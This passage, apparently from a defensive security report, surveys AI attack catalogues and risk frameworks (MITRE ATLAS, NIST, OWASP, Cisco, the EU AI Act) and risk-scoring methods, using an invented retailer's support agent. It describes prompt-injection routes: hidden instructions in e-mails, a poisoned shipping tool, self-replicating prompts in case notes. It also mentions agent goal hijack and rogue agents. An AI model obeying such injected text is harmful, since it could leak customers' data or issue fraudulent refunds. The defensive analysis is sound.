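MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and others as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and relaunched it under its current name a year later, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both catalogues are large tables in which each column is a tactic, meaning something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access or getting data out. Each column lists techniques for achieving that tactic, many of which have sub-techniques. For example, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) can be direct, indirect or triggered. ATLAS also describes mitigations and contains case studies.

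Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, but two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means gaining access to a model, for example through its public interface. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on the model, for example by building a substitute model to practise on.

The case studies show how techniques combine. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, retells one from November 2025 in which attackers targeted banks and cryptocurrency platforms that check new customers by video. The attackers collected details about their victims from social media and obtained face-swapping software. They fed the false video into the app through a virtual camera instead of a real one, and the software that checks for a live person accepted it. They could then open accounts in other people's names. A defender can look for the step easiest to block, which here may be the virtual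 camera.

Another case study covers the hijacking of financial transactions through Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which is close to the retailer's own worry. The collection mixes criminal attacks with demonstrations by researchers, such as a bypass of the Cylance anti-malware product, so its total of fifty case studies cannot be used to estimate how often criminals carry out such attacks.

ATLAS has grown quickly. It launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. The release of 27 May 2026 has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council, a certification body for security staff, lists 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Its technique count is higher, probably because it includes sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a new version every month, so any count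 should be quoted with its release date.

Much of the catalogue's recent growth concerns agents. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on a first set of agent techniques in autumn 2025, and its examples of misused tools include sending e-mail, changing documents and updating customer records. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 further techniques and sub-techniques from a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. There is good reason to involve these companies because they see many attacks, but as a result the catalogue probably reflects the problems of banks and software firms better than those of a small shop or a school.

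A team can't rely on ATLAS alone. An intruder who steals a clerk's password and edits the returns policy has used no AI technique, so ATT&CK is the better reference for that attack. The division between the two catalogues is also changing. Version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, added AI-focused techniques to the general catalogue, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

### NIST's taxonomy and its 2026 draft

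NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy that Hamin and five co-authors published in March 2025, starts from the properties of an attack. It sorts attacks by five questions:

- Is the target a predictive system, such as an image classifier, or a generative one, such as a language model?
- At which stage of the life cycle does the attack happen, for example during training or in use?
- What does the attacker want to achieve?
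- What can the attacker control, such as training data, the model or only the queries?
- How much does the attacker know about the system?

In the planned tuning on past letters, the attack targets a generative model during training. The attacker wants the model to give wrong answers, controls a small part of the training data and may know nothing about the model's design. These details narrow the choice of defences. The company can screen the letters before training, but a filter on incoming mail would miss letters already in the archive.

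The 2025 edition was the first with an index that gives each attack a number. For generative AI, the index has five groups: attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, misuse, and supply chain attacks. An attack can appear in several groups. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) is listed under availability, integrity and privacy because it can stall the agent, get a false refund approved or extract an address. A team using NIST's index can start from an attack's effect, which suits a risk register that already lists harms, whereas in ATLAS it would look up the technique first and then follow the attack to its effect.

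The taxonomy is based on research literature. A NIST presentation on the 2025 edition mentions a search that found more than 11,354 papers on such attacks since 2021. NIST says the taxonomy covers the "most widely studied and effective attacks", but researchers don't necessarily study what criminals do. Researchers can easily attack an image classifier in a laboratory, but would find it hard to write a paper about a fraud that depends on one retailer's refund rules.

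The edition is weakest on agents. Its section on agent security is less than a page long, although agents also come up under indirect prompt injection. The index entry "Compromising connected resources" covers a wide range of harm, and the only attack listed under supply chain is model poisoning. The retailer's team therefore found no separate entry for a poisoned shipping tool.

NIST's draft successor of 9 November 2026, SP 2400-102, concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them next to the general one. Hamin and colleagues still arrange attacks by type of machine learning, life cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so companies that already sort their findings this way should not have to start again.

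### Cisco's attempt to join attacks and harmful content

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy mainly describe what attackers do to AI systems. A company also has to worry about what its system writes. If a prankster gets its AI support agent to send racist replies in the company's name, the company has a problem even though no money or data was stolen.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* of December 2025 lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and adds 25 categories of harmful content to the same scheme. An objective is the reason for an attack, such as Goal Hijacking, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as Direct Prompt Injection. The level below sub-techniques is procedures, the exact instructions and tools an attacker uses. Cisco does not count these because they are too numerous and change too quickly.

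There is a good argument for covering content safety and security together. One hostile message can get past a content filter and draw out confidential data at the same time, and a company with separate teams for content and security may investigate it twice or not at all. The drawback is a longer list that mixes different kinds of problem. A racist reply, for example, is a harm that can occur without an attack, whereas prompt injection is a method of attack. Cisco also files each technique under one objective, though it acknowledges that techniques often serve several. NIST repeats entries under different objectives, which is less tidy but shows more of what an attack can do.

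Cisco's comparison of frameworks reflects its interest as a vendor. It rates five approaches on seven points, and only Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets a "No" for multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had already published its agent techniques with Zenity, including one for stealing data through an agent's tools. "Partial" would have been fairer. Cisco's framework may still be useful to a company that wants one list for both teams.

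### Gaps in the catalogues

A catalogue can only list attacks that somebody has noticed and described. ATLAS gained 35 techniques between September 2025 and May 2026. Attackers were probably using some of them before ATLAS listed them, but a team that finished its map in September 2025 would have found no entries for them.

Even a known technique covers many possible attacks. *SoK* points out that the ATLAS techniques for language models, document retrieval and agents mostly concern the channel, goal or stage of an attack. Only three named techniques, and a list of strategies under another, cover how attackers construct the hostile text. "LLM Prompt Injection" in the retailer's table therefore includes many possible e-mails, from a crude order to a polite letter that cites an invented consumer law. Testing only the crude order would provide little evidence about the letter, so an attack success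 rate is always specific to the set of messages tested.

Known attacks can also become more dangerous. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a British government account of recent attacks in which AI agents broke into organisations' ordinary internet-facing systems. The agents used no new weaknesses, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The same could happen to attacks on the retailer. If automated fraud raised the number of hostile e-mails from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, the residual loss would rise from $1,200 to $12,000 without any change to the map or the catalogues.

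The largest gap is that attack catalogues seldom contain frequencies or costs. Since 2025 ATLAS has had a maturity field, and Cunningham and Dotter present the filter built on it as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A technique is "feasible", for example, if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. Evidence that an attack has happened is useful, but a technique that one skilled group used once can have better evidence behind it than one that hundreds of customers will try next month.

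*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats (2026)* adds frequency by ranking 333 ATT&CK techniques, mainly by how many known attackers or other entities use them. A technique goes in the top tier if it has at least ten users, if it has at least six and ATT&CK lists no more than two sources of data that could reveal it, or if it is linked to certain vulnerabilities that ransomware groups exploit. Of the remaining techniques, those with at least three users go in the second tier and the rest go in the third.

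This is a sensible way to start, but it counts how many groups use a technique, not how often they use it. It also carries over poorly to AI. MITRE had published explicit links to ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 techniques, so the researchers had to infer the rest at the level of tactics. A hospital can use the ranking to decide which ordinary intrusions to watch for, but not to estimate how often someone will try to deceive its AI.

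### More entry points can mean less risk

The number of rows in the table is a poor measure of risk. Having a clerk approve refunds above $30 adds an entry point, because a fraudster can now try to mislead the clerk as well, but it reduces the retailer's estimated loss from $3,600 to $1,200 a year. If the retailer later raises the approval threshold to $300, the estimated loss rises even though the map gains no entry points.

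Manadhata and Wing's weights deal with only part of this problem. They can account for the approval step, which reduces the damage that the refund function can do alone, but not for how often each entry point is attacked. Two entry points may have the same damage potential and require the same effort, even if one receives a thousand hostile messages a year and the other none. A manual that only a trusted manufacturer can edit, for example, may never carry an attack.

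### When any text can act as a command

In a conventional program, the programmers decide which input can reach which function. A program that displays a tracking result, for example, cannot be made to issue a refund by the wording of the delivery note. A language model processes the delivery note together with the rest of its input, and any sentence in the note may influence what the model does next.

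A team should therefore count the routes from text to action. While it works, the support agent reads text from four sources: e-mail, tracking results, case notes, and policies and manuals. It can take four actions: issue refunds, look up addresses, query parcels and reply. This makes 4 × 4 = 16 routes, unless something outside the model blocks a combination. Adding a calendar tool that can only book appointments creates four more routes. If the calendar also returns text that other people wrote, there are five sources and five actions, so the total rises to 25, while a list of entry points would grow by only one.

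Routes can also form loops. ATLAS lists a technique called LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in which a hostile instruction makes the model repeat that instruction in its output. Suppose the agent copies such an instruction into a reply, and a clerk pastes the reply into the case notes. The instruction is now in the document store, where the agent may find it while helping somebody else, and the diagram shows the note as coming from a trusted employee.

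A model cannot reliably tell whose text led it to make a tool call, so a cautious team gives each call the trust level of the least trusted person whose text the model has read in that session. If the agent has opened a stranger's e-mail, any refund it then requests counts as the stranger's request, even if the last thing it read was the returns policy. Under this rule, nearly all of a support agent's tool calls are mapped as low-trust, because nearly every session begins with a stranger's e-mail.

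### Why the map comes before the estimate

Drawing the map is useful even if the team can't say how likely each attack is, because nobody can estimate the expected loss for a route that nobody has listed. The figure of 1,000 fraud attempts a year covered only e-mail. Once delivery notes are on the map, engineers can log suspicious ones and test what the agent does with them. If none turn up in a year, the company has some evidence about how often they occur.

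A map can also help set priorities before good figures are available. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2026) investigated OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It matched attack patterns to ATLAS, diagrammed how one step leads to the next, and identified the chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint can stop several attacks at once.

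The retailer also has a chokepoint, because the agent has to call the refund function before any money leaves, whether the hostile text arrives in an e-mail, a delivery note or an old case note. A limit on that function also works against attacks that use entry points the team has overlooked or wordings that no catalogue contains. It would not protect the woman whose address the agent might reveal in a reply, because sending a reply doesn't involve the refund function.

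## General rankings by top-ten lists, priority levels and legal classes

The retailer's team has mapped ten points where an attacker can reach its support agent, but it has almost no figures for how often anyone will try. Many teams in that position use a published ranking. NIST, the European Union and the security organisation OWASP each produced one without seeing the systems of the companies that use it. OWASP ranks weaknesses, NIST ranks security outcomes, and the EU sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

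### The OWASP Top 10 lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers write free guidance on secure software. Its Top 10 for web applications dates from 2003, and many companies treat it as a minimum standard. In 2023, OWASP volunteers published a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). They released a revised version, the 2025 edition, in November 2024 and added a list for agents in December 2025.

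| Position | LLM applications, 2025 edition | Agentic applications, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| 3 | Supply Chain | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Improper Output Handling | Unexpected Code Execution |
| 6 | Excessive Agency | Memory and Context Poisoning |
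| 7 | System Prompt Leakage | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Cascading Failures |
| 9 | Misinformation | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Rogue Agents |

The top entries largely describe the same attack. In an agent goal hijack, the attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, often by prompt injection. The fraudster's e-mail with white text on a white background is an example of both.

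The order rests on expert judgement. According to the introduction to the first LLM list, nearly 500 experts joined the project, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. They wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The 2025 edition describes a similar process of brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. More than a hundred people worked on the agent list. None of these lists gives a frequency or an average loss for its entries, so readers can't tell how much more serious the first entry is than the second.

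For its web list, by contrast, OWASP took eight of the ten categories in the 2021 edition from test results on more than 500,000 applications, and the other two from a survey of practitioners. OWASP says it keeps the survey because years can pass before testers can find a new kind of weakness reliably and at scale. That is a good argument for ranking language-model risks by vote, because the technology is young and comparable test data are scarce. But voters probably give extra weight to attacks that people are currently talking about, and each voter knows only some of the systems in use.

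Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth place in the 2023 edition to second in 2025. Model Theft lost its own entry, and Unbounded Consumption now covers part of it. Neither change shows that the attacks became more or less common. The retailer holds no model weights, so it can leave theft off its own list, but the model's developer has good reason to keep theft near the top because the weights may be its most valuable property.

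Several positions on the agent list are wrong for the support agent. Unexpected Code Execution is fifth, but the support agent can't run code. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication is seventh, but the retailer has only one agent. Memory and Context Poisoning, which is sixth, matters a good deal because customers' words end up in the case notes.

Misinformation, the ninth entry on the LLM list, has already cost a company money. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and the retailer's map of attack points has no row for such a case. Reading the whole OWASP list would have improved the map.

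A high rank also doesn't mean that a risk should be fixed first. Prompt injection ranks first, but nobody knows how to prevent it completely. Excessive Agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires, ranks only sixth. Yet one remedy for it, requiring a clerk to approve refunds above $30, cuts the retailer's estimated loss from prompt injection by two-thirds.

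OWASP numbers its entries by position, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM03 was training data poisoning in the 2023 edition and is supply chain risk in the 2025 edition. Citations should therefore include the edition, as with the AI RMF's subcategories.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework describes 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through these outcomes and note what AI changes about each. Their preliminary draft assumes that the reader already has a security programme. It has three focus areas:

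- Secure covers the protection of an organisation's own AI systems. The support agent belongs here, and the draft's examples include customer service organisations that use AI for first contact with customers.
- Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own defence, for example to sift through security alerts, along with the risks that such tools bring.
- Thwart covers protection against attackers who use AI. A criminal might imitate the finance director's voice to order a payment, and the retailer would face that threat even if it switched the support agent off.

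Each outcome gets a proposed priority in each focus area, so a full set has 318 priorities. Priority 1 ("high") marks the most critical outcomes, which an organisation should typically address first. Priority 2 ("moderate") comes next. Priority 3 ("foundational") marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent, and Megas and colleagues stress that it does not mean low priority. The priorities don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. Organisations may raise or lower them to suit their circumstances and risk tolerance.

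Four rows from the draft show how this works:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05: manage access permissions, with least privilege and separation of duties | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ID.AM-07: keep inventories of data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PR.DS-01: protect stored data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PR.DS-02: protect data in transit | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its job requires. It gets a 1 under Secure, which supports the retailer's decision to take the address database away from the agent. Data inventories also get a 1 under Secure, partly because a record of where training data came from and how it was later changed can help reveal poisoning. They get a 3 under Thwart, where Megas and colleagues found no way that AI-enabled attacks would change the task.

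The two rows on data protection are harder to explain. Megas and colleagues list almost the same concerns for both, and under Secure they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply" in each case. Yet they give stored data a 1 and data in transit a 3. They justify the 1 by saying that AI depends heavily on its data, even though the protective measures are the same as for other software. By that reasoning, the documents that travel from the store to the retailer's model seem to deserve a higher priority than 3.

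Recording the likelihood and impact of threats (ID.RA-04) has priority 1 in all three focus areas, but using those estimates to decide what to tackle first (ID.RA-05) has only priority 3 under Secure and 2 under the other two. This makes little sense as a work schedule, because the estimates aren't urgent if the decision that depends on them can wait. The priorities make more sense if they partly reflect where AI adds something new. Estimating the likelihood of prompt injection takes new knowledge, whereas ranking finished estimates is the same job as before.

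The draft therefore seems to mix how important an outcome is with how much AI changes it. Megas and colleagues call setting the priorities a "subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert knowledge or both.

### The dispute over the priorities

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments on all its parts. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session on 28 April reported that readers found the priority scheme unclear. Some wanted different names or an extra level. Others asked how NIST had arrived at the numbers, or what it meant when one outcome had different priorities in different focus areas. NIST offered four ways forward:

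1. Keep three levels, define them better and apply them consistently.
2. Use four levels, with a new one for work that has to come before everything else.
3. Replace the priorities with an indicator of how far AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones, on a scale of minimal, significant and substantial.
4. Drop the priorities and keep the explanations and references.

NIST preferred the fourth option. Its most practical reason is that security managers may use the Profile to justify spending, and a priority of 3 would weaken the case for something their organisation urgently needs. For example, authenticating users, services and hardware (PR.AA-03) has priority 3 under Secure. If anyone on the retailer's network could edit the returns policy without a password, fixing that should come before almost everything else, but a finance director who saw the 3 might ask why it couldn't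 wait.

NIST also argued that no single order of priorities would suit all the Profile's readers, because priorities differ between health care, retail and critical infrastructure. A company that also uses another profile with its own priorities would first have to reconcile the two, and companies in the same sector might do so differently. AI is also changing so fast that today's priority may soon be routine. NIST's existing profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services do not set priorities.

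The objection about conflicting profiles is convincing. The one about rapid change is weaker, because the explanations will also go out of date and NIST will have to revise them anyway. Most of the themes NIST lists from the comments are requests for a clearer ranking, and none is a request to have no ranking.

NIST's own material gives reasons to keep a general ranking. NIST (2026) reported hearing at its January 2026 workshop that security chiefs were already fully occupied with current operations and "could benefit from prioritization". The April essay also acknowledges that priorities help organisations with limited resources decide what to do first. A large bank can hire people to work through 106 outcomes in three focus areas, while a small retailer probably has one person for the job, who also looks after the payment system. The organisations with the fewest resources would therefore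 lose most if the priority numbers were removed.

Shortening the list can also help such readers. Rasmussen, a security practitioner, asked NIST to reduce the number of entries and suggested 27 control objectives, a selection he described as subjective. A shorter list is easier to adopt, but an organisation may never think of an entry that somebody else has removed, whereas it can raise a listed entry from priority 3 to priority 1.

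The third option deserved more attention than it got. NIST can't know whether data inventories are urgent for a given company, but it can judge how much AI changes the work of keeping them. Rating that change would give a security manager a list of the places where existing routines are no longer enough. It would also separate how urgent a task is from how much AI changes it, which the December numbers seem to combine.

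Even without priorities, the Profile may keep a crude version of this indicator. NIST wants to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with a statement that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme. A team short of time could then start with the outcomes that lack this statement. It would still need to address the other outcomes, because ordinary practices have to cover the AI system too. NIST's example is encryption, which works the same way for model weights as for other stored data.

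The dispute was still open in late 2026. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a session on 12 May, two weeks after the first session, still showed spreadsheets with a priority column and presented sorting by priority as a feature. These were layouts for the existing text, so they are weak evidence of a change of mind. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) listed the Profile's stability over time and ideas for specific risk-based guidance among the themes of the January workshop. These two themes are in tension, because a document without priorities goes out of date more slowly but gives less specific guidance.

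In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no new draft. The December 2025 numbers are therefore the only ones available, and NIST has said it would prefer to remove them. A company can use them to prompt discussion, but writing them into a policy or a supplier contract would be unwise.

### Risk classes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk much as security teams do, by the probability and severity of harm, but its rules for high-risk systems concern harm to people. The $3,600 a year that the retailer might lose to refund fraud does not affect the legal class of its agent.

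People usually describe the Act as having four classes:

- It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring.
- High-risk systems may enter the market only if they meet a long list of requirements. They include safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing.
- Some systems carry a duty of transparency. A chatbot, for example, has to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
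- The remaining systems have few or no duties specific to AI.

Legislators defined these classes in advance, and the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses. A company classifies its own system by the system's intended purpose. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, so the developer of the retailer's model may have duties that the retailer does not.

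The class says little about exposure to attack, as four systems at the retailer show. The last three are new to the example.

| System | Likely legal class | Who can feed it text or data |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent with refund function | Transparency duty | Anyone with an e-mail account |
| Spam filter on the company's inbox | No specific duties | Anyone with an e-mail account |
| Assistant that decides by e-mail which customers may pay in instalments | High-risk, because it assesses creditworthiness | Anyone with an e-mail account |
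| Planner that assigns warehouse shifts by workers' past performance, on a computer with no network connection | High-risk, because it allocates work by individual behaviour | Two members of staff |

The support agent is highly exposed to attack despite its low legal class. The shift planner is in a high legal class but is hard to attack, because an outsider would have to get into the building or bribe an employee. Its high class under the Act is still justified, because it can treat workers unfairly every week without any attacker, and a person who loses shifts loses income and may not know why.

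A system's legal class and its exposure to attack can also change independently. If the retailer lets the support agent issue refunds, attackers gain a way to steal money, but the agent's legal class stays the same. The agent becomes high-risk if it is allowed to decide which customers can pay by instalments, even if this adds no new entry points.

The agent could endanger the woman by disclosing her address, but this doesn't move it into a higher class under the AI Act, because answering customers' mail is not on the list of high-risk uses. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fills part of this gap by requiring security appropriate to the risk for personal data, whatever the class of the system that handles it. A retailer that neglected security because its agent was "low risk" under the AI Act could therefore break the GDPR.

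### Attacks named in Article 15

The Act deals with attacks separately in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err) and confidentiality attacks.

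The Article also lists flaws in the model itself, but it doesn't name prompt injection. A hostile e-mail to the instalment assistant probably counts as an input designed to make the model err, but that phrase better describes an altered image that fools a classifier than a message containing instructions. A supplier who works only from the four named attacks might test the training data thoroughly but barely test how the assistant handles incoming e-mail.

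Article 15 doesn't rank the attacks. Appropriate measures depend on the circumstances and the risks, so the shift planner and the instalment assistant can need very different ones although both are high-risk. For the planner, it may be enough to control who can edit the work records and to log every change. The assistant needs tests with hostile e-mails and a limit on what it can approve alone. Once the legal class triggers the duty to protect a system, the map of its attack surface shows where protection is needed.

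The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and its transparency duty for chatbots since 2 August 2026. The original Act set deadlines of 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these deadlines, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Many guides still give the original dates, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a more reliable source for a company's deadline.

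If the retailer launches the instalment assistant next month, fraudsters can send it malicious messages the same day, even if the deadline for Article 15 is later.

### Using a general ranking in one organisation

A general ranking has to rely on some kind of average, so it can be wrong for most of its users. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies have chatbots with tools, and attackers who misuse those tools cost each of them $10,000 a year. The other 80 have chatbots without tools and lose nothing this way. Wrong answers cost all 100 companies $1,500 a year each. Misuse of tools costs an average of $2,000 per company, so an accurate general ranking puts it above wrong answers, even though wrong answers cost 80 of the 100 companies more.

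An organisation could correct its risk ranking within minutes by checking whether its chatbot has tools. Facts about who can reach a system, what it is allowed to do and what it can disclose should therefore override a risk's position on a general list. The December draft of the Cyber AI Profile allows such changes, and OWASP has no power to forbid them. It helps to write down the reason for each change, such as "We moved code execution to the bottom because the agent can't run code." The next reviewer can easily check this and will notice if the agent has since gained that ability.

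General rankings are more useful for finding omissions. A team that goes through all ten OWASP entries has to address each one, including those it would not have thought of. The rankings also provide a reasonable default order when nobody can estimate likelihoods. Testing an agent against prompt injection first then makes more sense than starting with a random entry.

General rankings can also help people argue for security work. An engineer who wants two weeks to test the agent will be more persuasive if they point out that prompt injection is first on OWASP's list than if they describe a personal worry. But relying on the list can do damage if it becomes the whole security programme. Neither a supplier's promise of protection against the OWASP Top 10 nor a certificate is a substitute for testing the finished agent.

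A legal class is different because the company can't overrule it. The retailer has to bring the shift planner up to the Act's standard by the deadline, even if few people can access the planner. It also has to secure the support agent now, even if the Act requires little of it. If both tasks need the same engineers, the company would put the planner first if it went by legal class alone, and the agent first if it went by OWASP's lists. To decide, it needs its own estimates of harm and a fixed date for the legal work.

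The retailer can already prioritise some of the work on its support agent. Protecting the addresses in old case notes comes first, because the company tolerates no disclosure of them and the agent can still read them. Testing the delivery notes comes next, because nobody has yet tried an attack through them. Defences against code execution can wait until the agent can run code.

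## How risk is scored for one particular system

General rankings and legal classes don't give the retailer risk estimates for its own agent. Organisations usually estimate such risks with a matrix of likelihood and impact, vulnerability scores or simulated financial losses. Researchers have also proposed fixed rules tied to MITRE ATLAS.

Both attacks compared here use the support agent to get at notes on earlier cases, which it can still read. In one, outsiders send e-mails with hidden instructions telling the agent to reply with notes about other customers. In the other, an intruder at the shipping firm alters the tracking tool so that every answer it returns contains the same kind of hidden instructions. The risk register still lists refund fraud separately. All figures for the retailer are invented.

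| Risk | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile e-mails | 200 | 1% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Compromised shipping tool | 0.1 (one in ten years) | 50% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

The tool is a larger risk than the inbox, even though the inbox receives 2,000 times as many attempted attacks. A successful attack by e-mail exposes a handful of customers, but an altered tool reaches everyone who asks about a parcel, so it could expose thousands before anybody notices.

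### The likelihood-and-impact matrix

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. A team chooses a band for each, and the cell where the two bands meet gives the rating. The retailer numbers its bands from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two chosen numbers. A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high.

| How often it succeeds | Under $10,000 (1) | $10,000 to $100,000 (2) | Over $100,000 (3) |
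|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Once a year to once in ten years (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than once in ten years (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Hostile e-mails succeed twice a year and cost $20,000 each time, so they score 6, which is high. The shipping tool causes a $1 million loss once in twenty years, so it scores 3, which is medium. The matrix therefore ranks a risk of $40,000 a year above one of $50,000 a year. The tool's loss is fifty times as large as the loss from an e-mail, but it is only one band higher.

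Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a matrix has two bands on each scale, divided at a yearly chance of 50% and a loss of $500,000, and rates a risk medium if one of its values is in the upper band and low if neither is. A 10% chance of losing $650,000 has an expected loss of $65,000 and rates medium. A 35% chance of losing $400,000 has an expected loss of $140,000 and rates low. If all of a company's risks lie on the straight line between these two on a plot of chance against loss, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, and ranking them at random would be better. Security risks often have roughly this pattern, with many small frauds and few disasters.

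Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. In the retailer's matrix, two losses a year of $11,000 each and fifty losses a year of $90,000 each both score 6, although the yearly totals are $22,000 and $4.5 million.

The cells also cannot show where to spend money. A filter that cuts successful e-mails from 2 to 1.1 a year would save $18,000 but leave the rating at 6. A further cut from 1.1 to 0.9 would save only $4,000 but lower the rating to 4. A manager who has to show progress on the matrix would therefore pay for the cut that saves less.

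Choosing better colours only helps up to a point. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix's ratings match the underlying numbers. One reasonable condition is that every risk rated high should be larger than every risk rated low. The lowest likelihood band includes chances close to zero, and a tiny chance of losing $1 million is a tiny expected loss. A matrix that meets the condition therefore cannot give a high rating to anything in that band, including the shipping tool, however bad the consequences.

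The band numbers are also a problem because they are ordinal, which means they give an order but no distances. A 3 is more than a 1, but not necessarily three times as much, so multiplying two of them has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the band numbers with ranges of real values and probability distributions, which keep the uncertainty visible throughout the analysis.

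Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who acknowledges Cox's criticisms, still values matrices because they give quick results in a workshop and provoke discussion that he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. If customer service rates the shipping tool a 1 and the head of security rates it a 3, they can discuss why they disagree. The retailer could hold that discussion and then record the frequencies and losses that people had in mind, instead of the band numbers.

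### CVSS and EPSS

Security teams usually score flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. An assessor records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and whether it depends on a user's action. The assessor also rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to connected systems, which matters for an agent because its tools can affect those systems.

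CVSS does not measure financial loss, and its base score does not estimate how often anyone will attack. Its weights come from expert opinion. NIST (2022) compared scores from the version 3 equation with the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS and found a close match. This is evidence that the equation does what its designers intended, but not that a flaw scored 8 costs companies more than one scored 6.

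The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. Suppose one software library at the retailer has a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1%, and another has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 and an EPSS probability of 40%. The second flaw probably deserves attention first, though the order could change if only the first library runs on the server with the customer database. Ahmed (2026), in *Why Vulnerability Management Must Move Beyond CVSS*, recommends adding this kind of context, along with exploitability and the paths an attacker could take.

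EPSS helps little with the two attacks on the case notes. It covers vulnerabilities in the public CVE list, and the retailer's particular combination of model, notes and tools has no entry there. Its probability also refers to exploitation anywhere in the world, so the retailer can't use it as the chance of an attack on its own agent when calculating expected loss.

### AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for the traits of an agent. OWASP reasons that autonomy, tools and memory make an existing flaw more dangerous. For example, a database flaw does more damage in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting program. The AIVSS project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Ken Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security vendor Spektion still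 gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026.

The assessor scores ten traits as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). The right-hand column gives plausible scores for the support agent.

| Trait | What earns a full score | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
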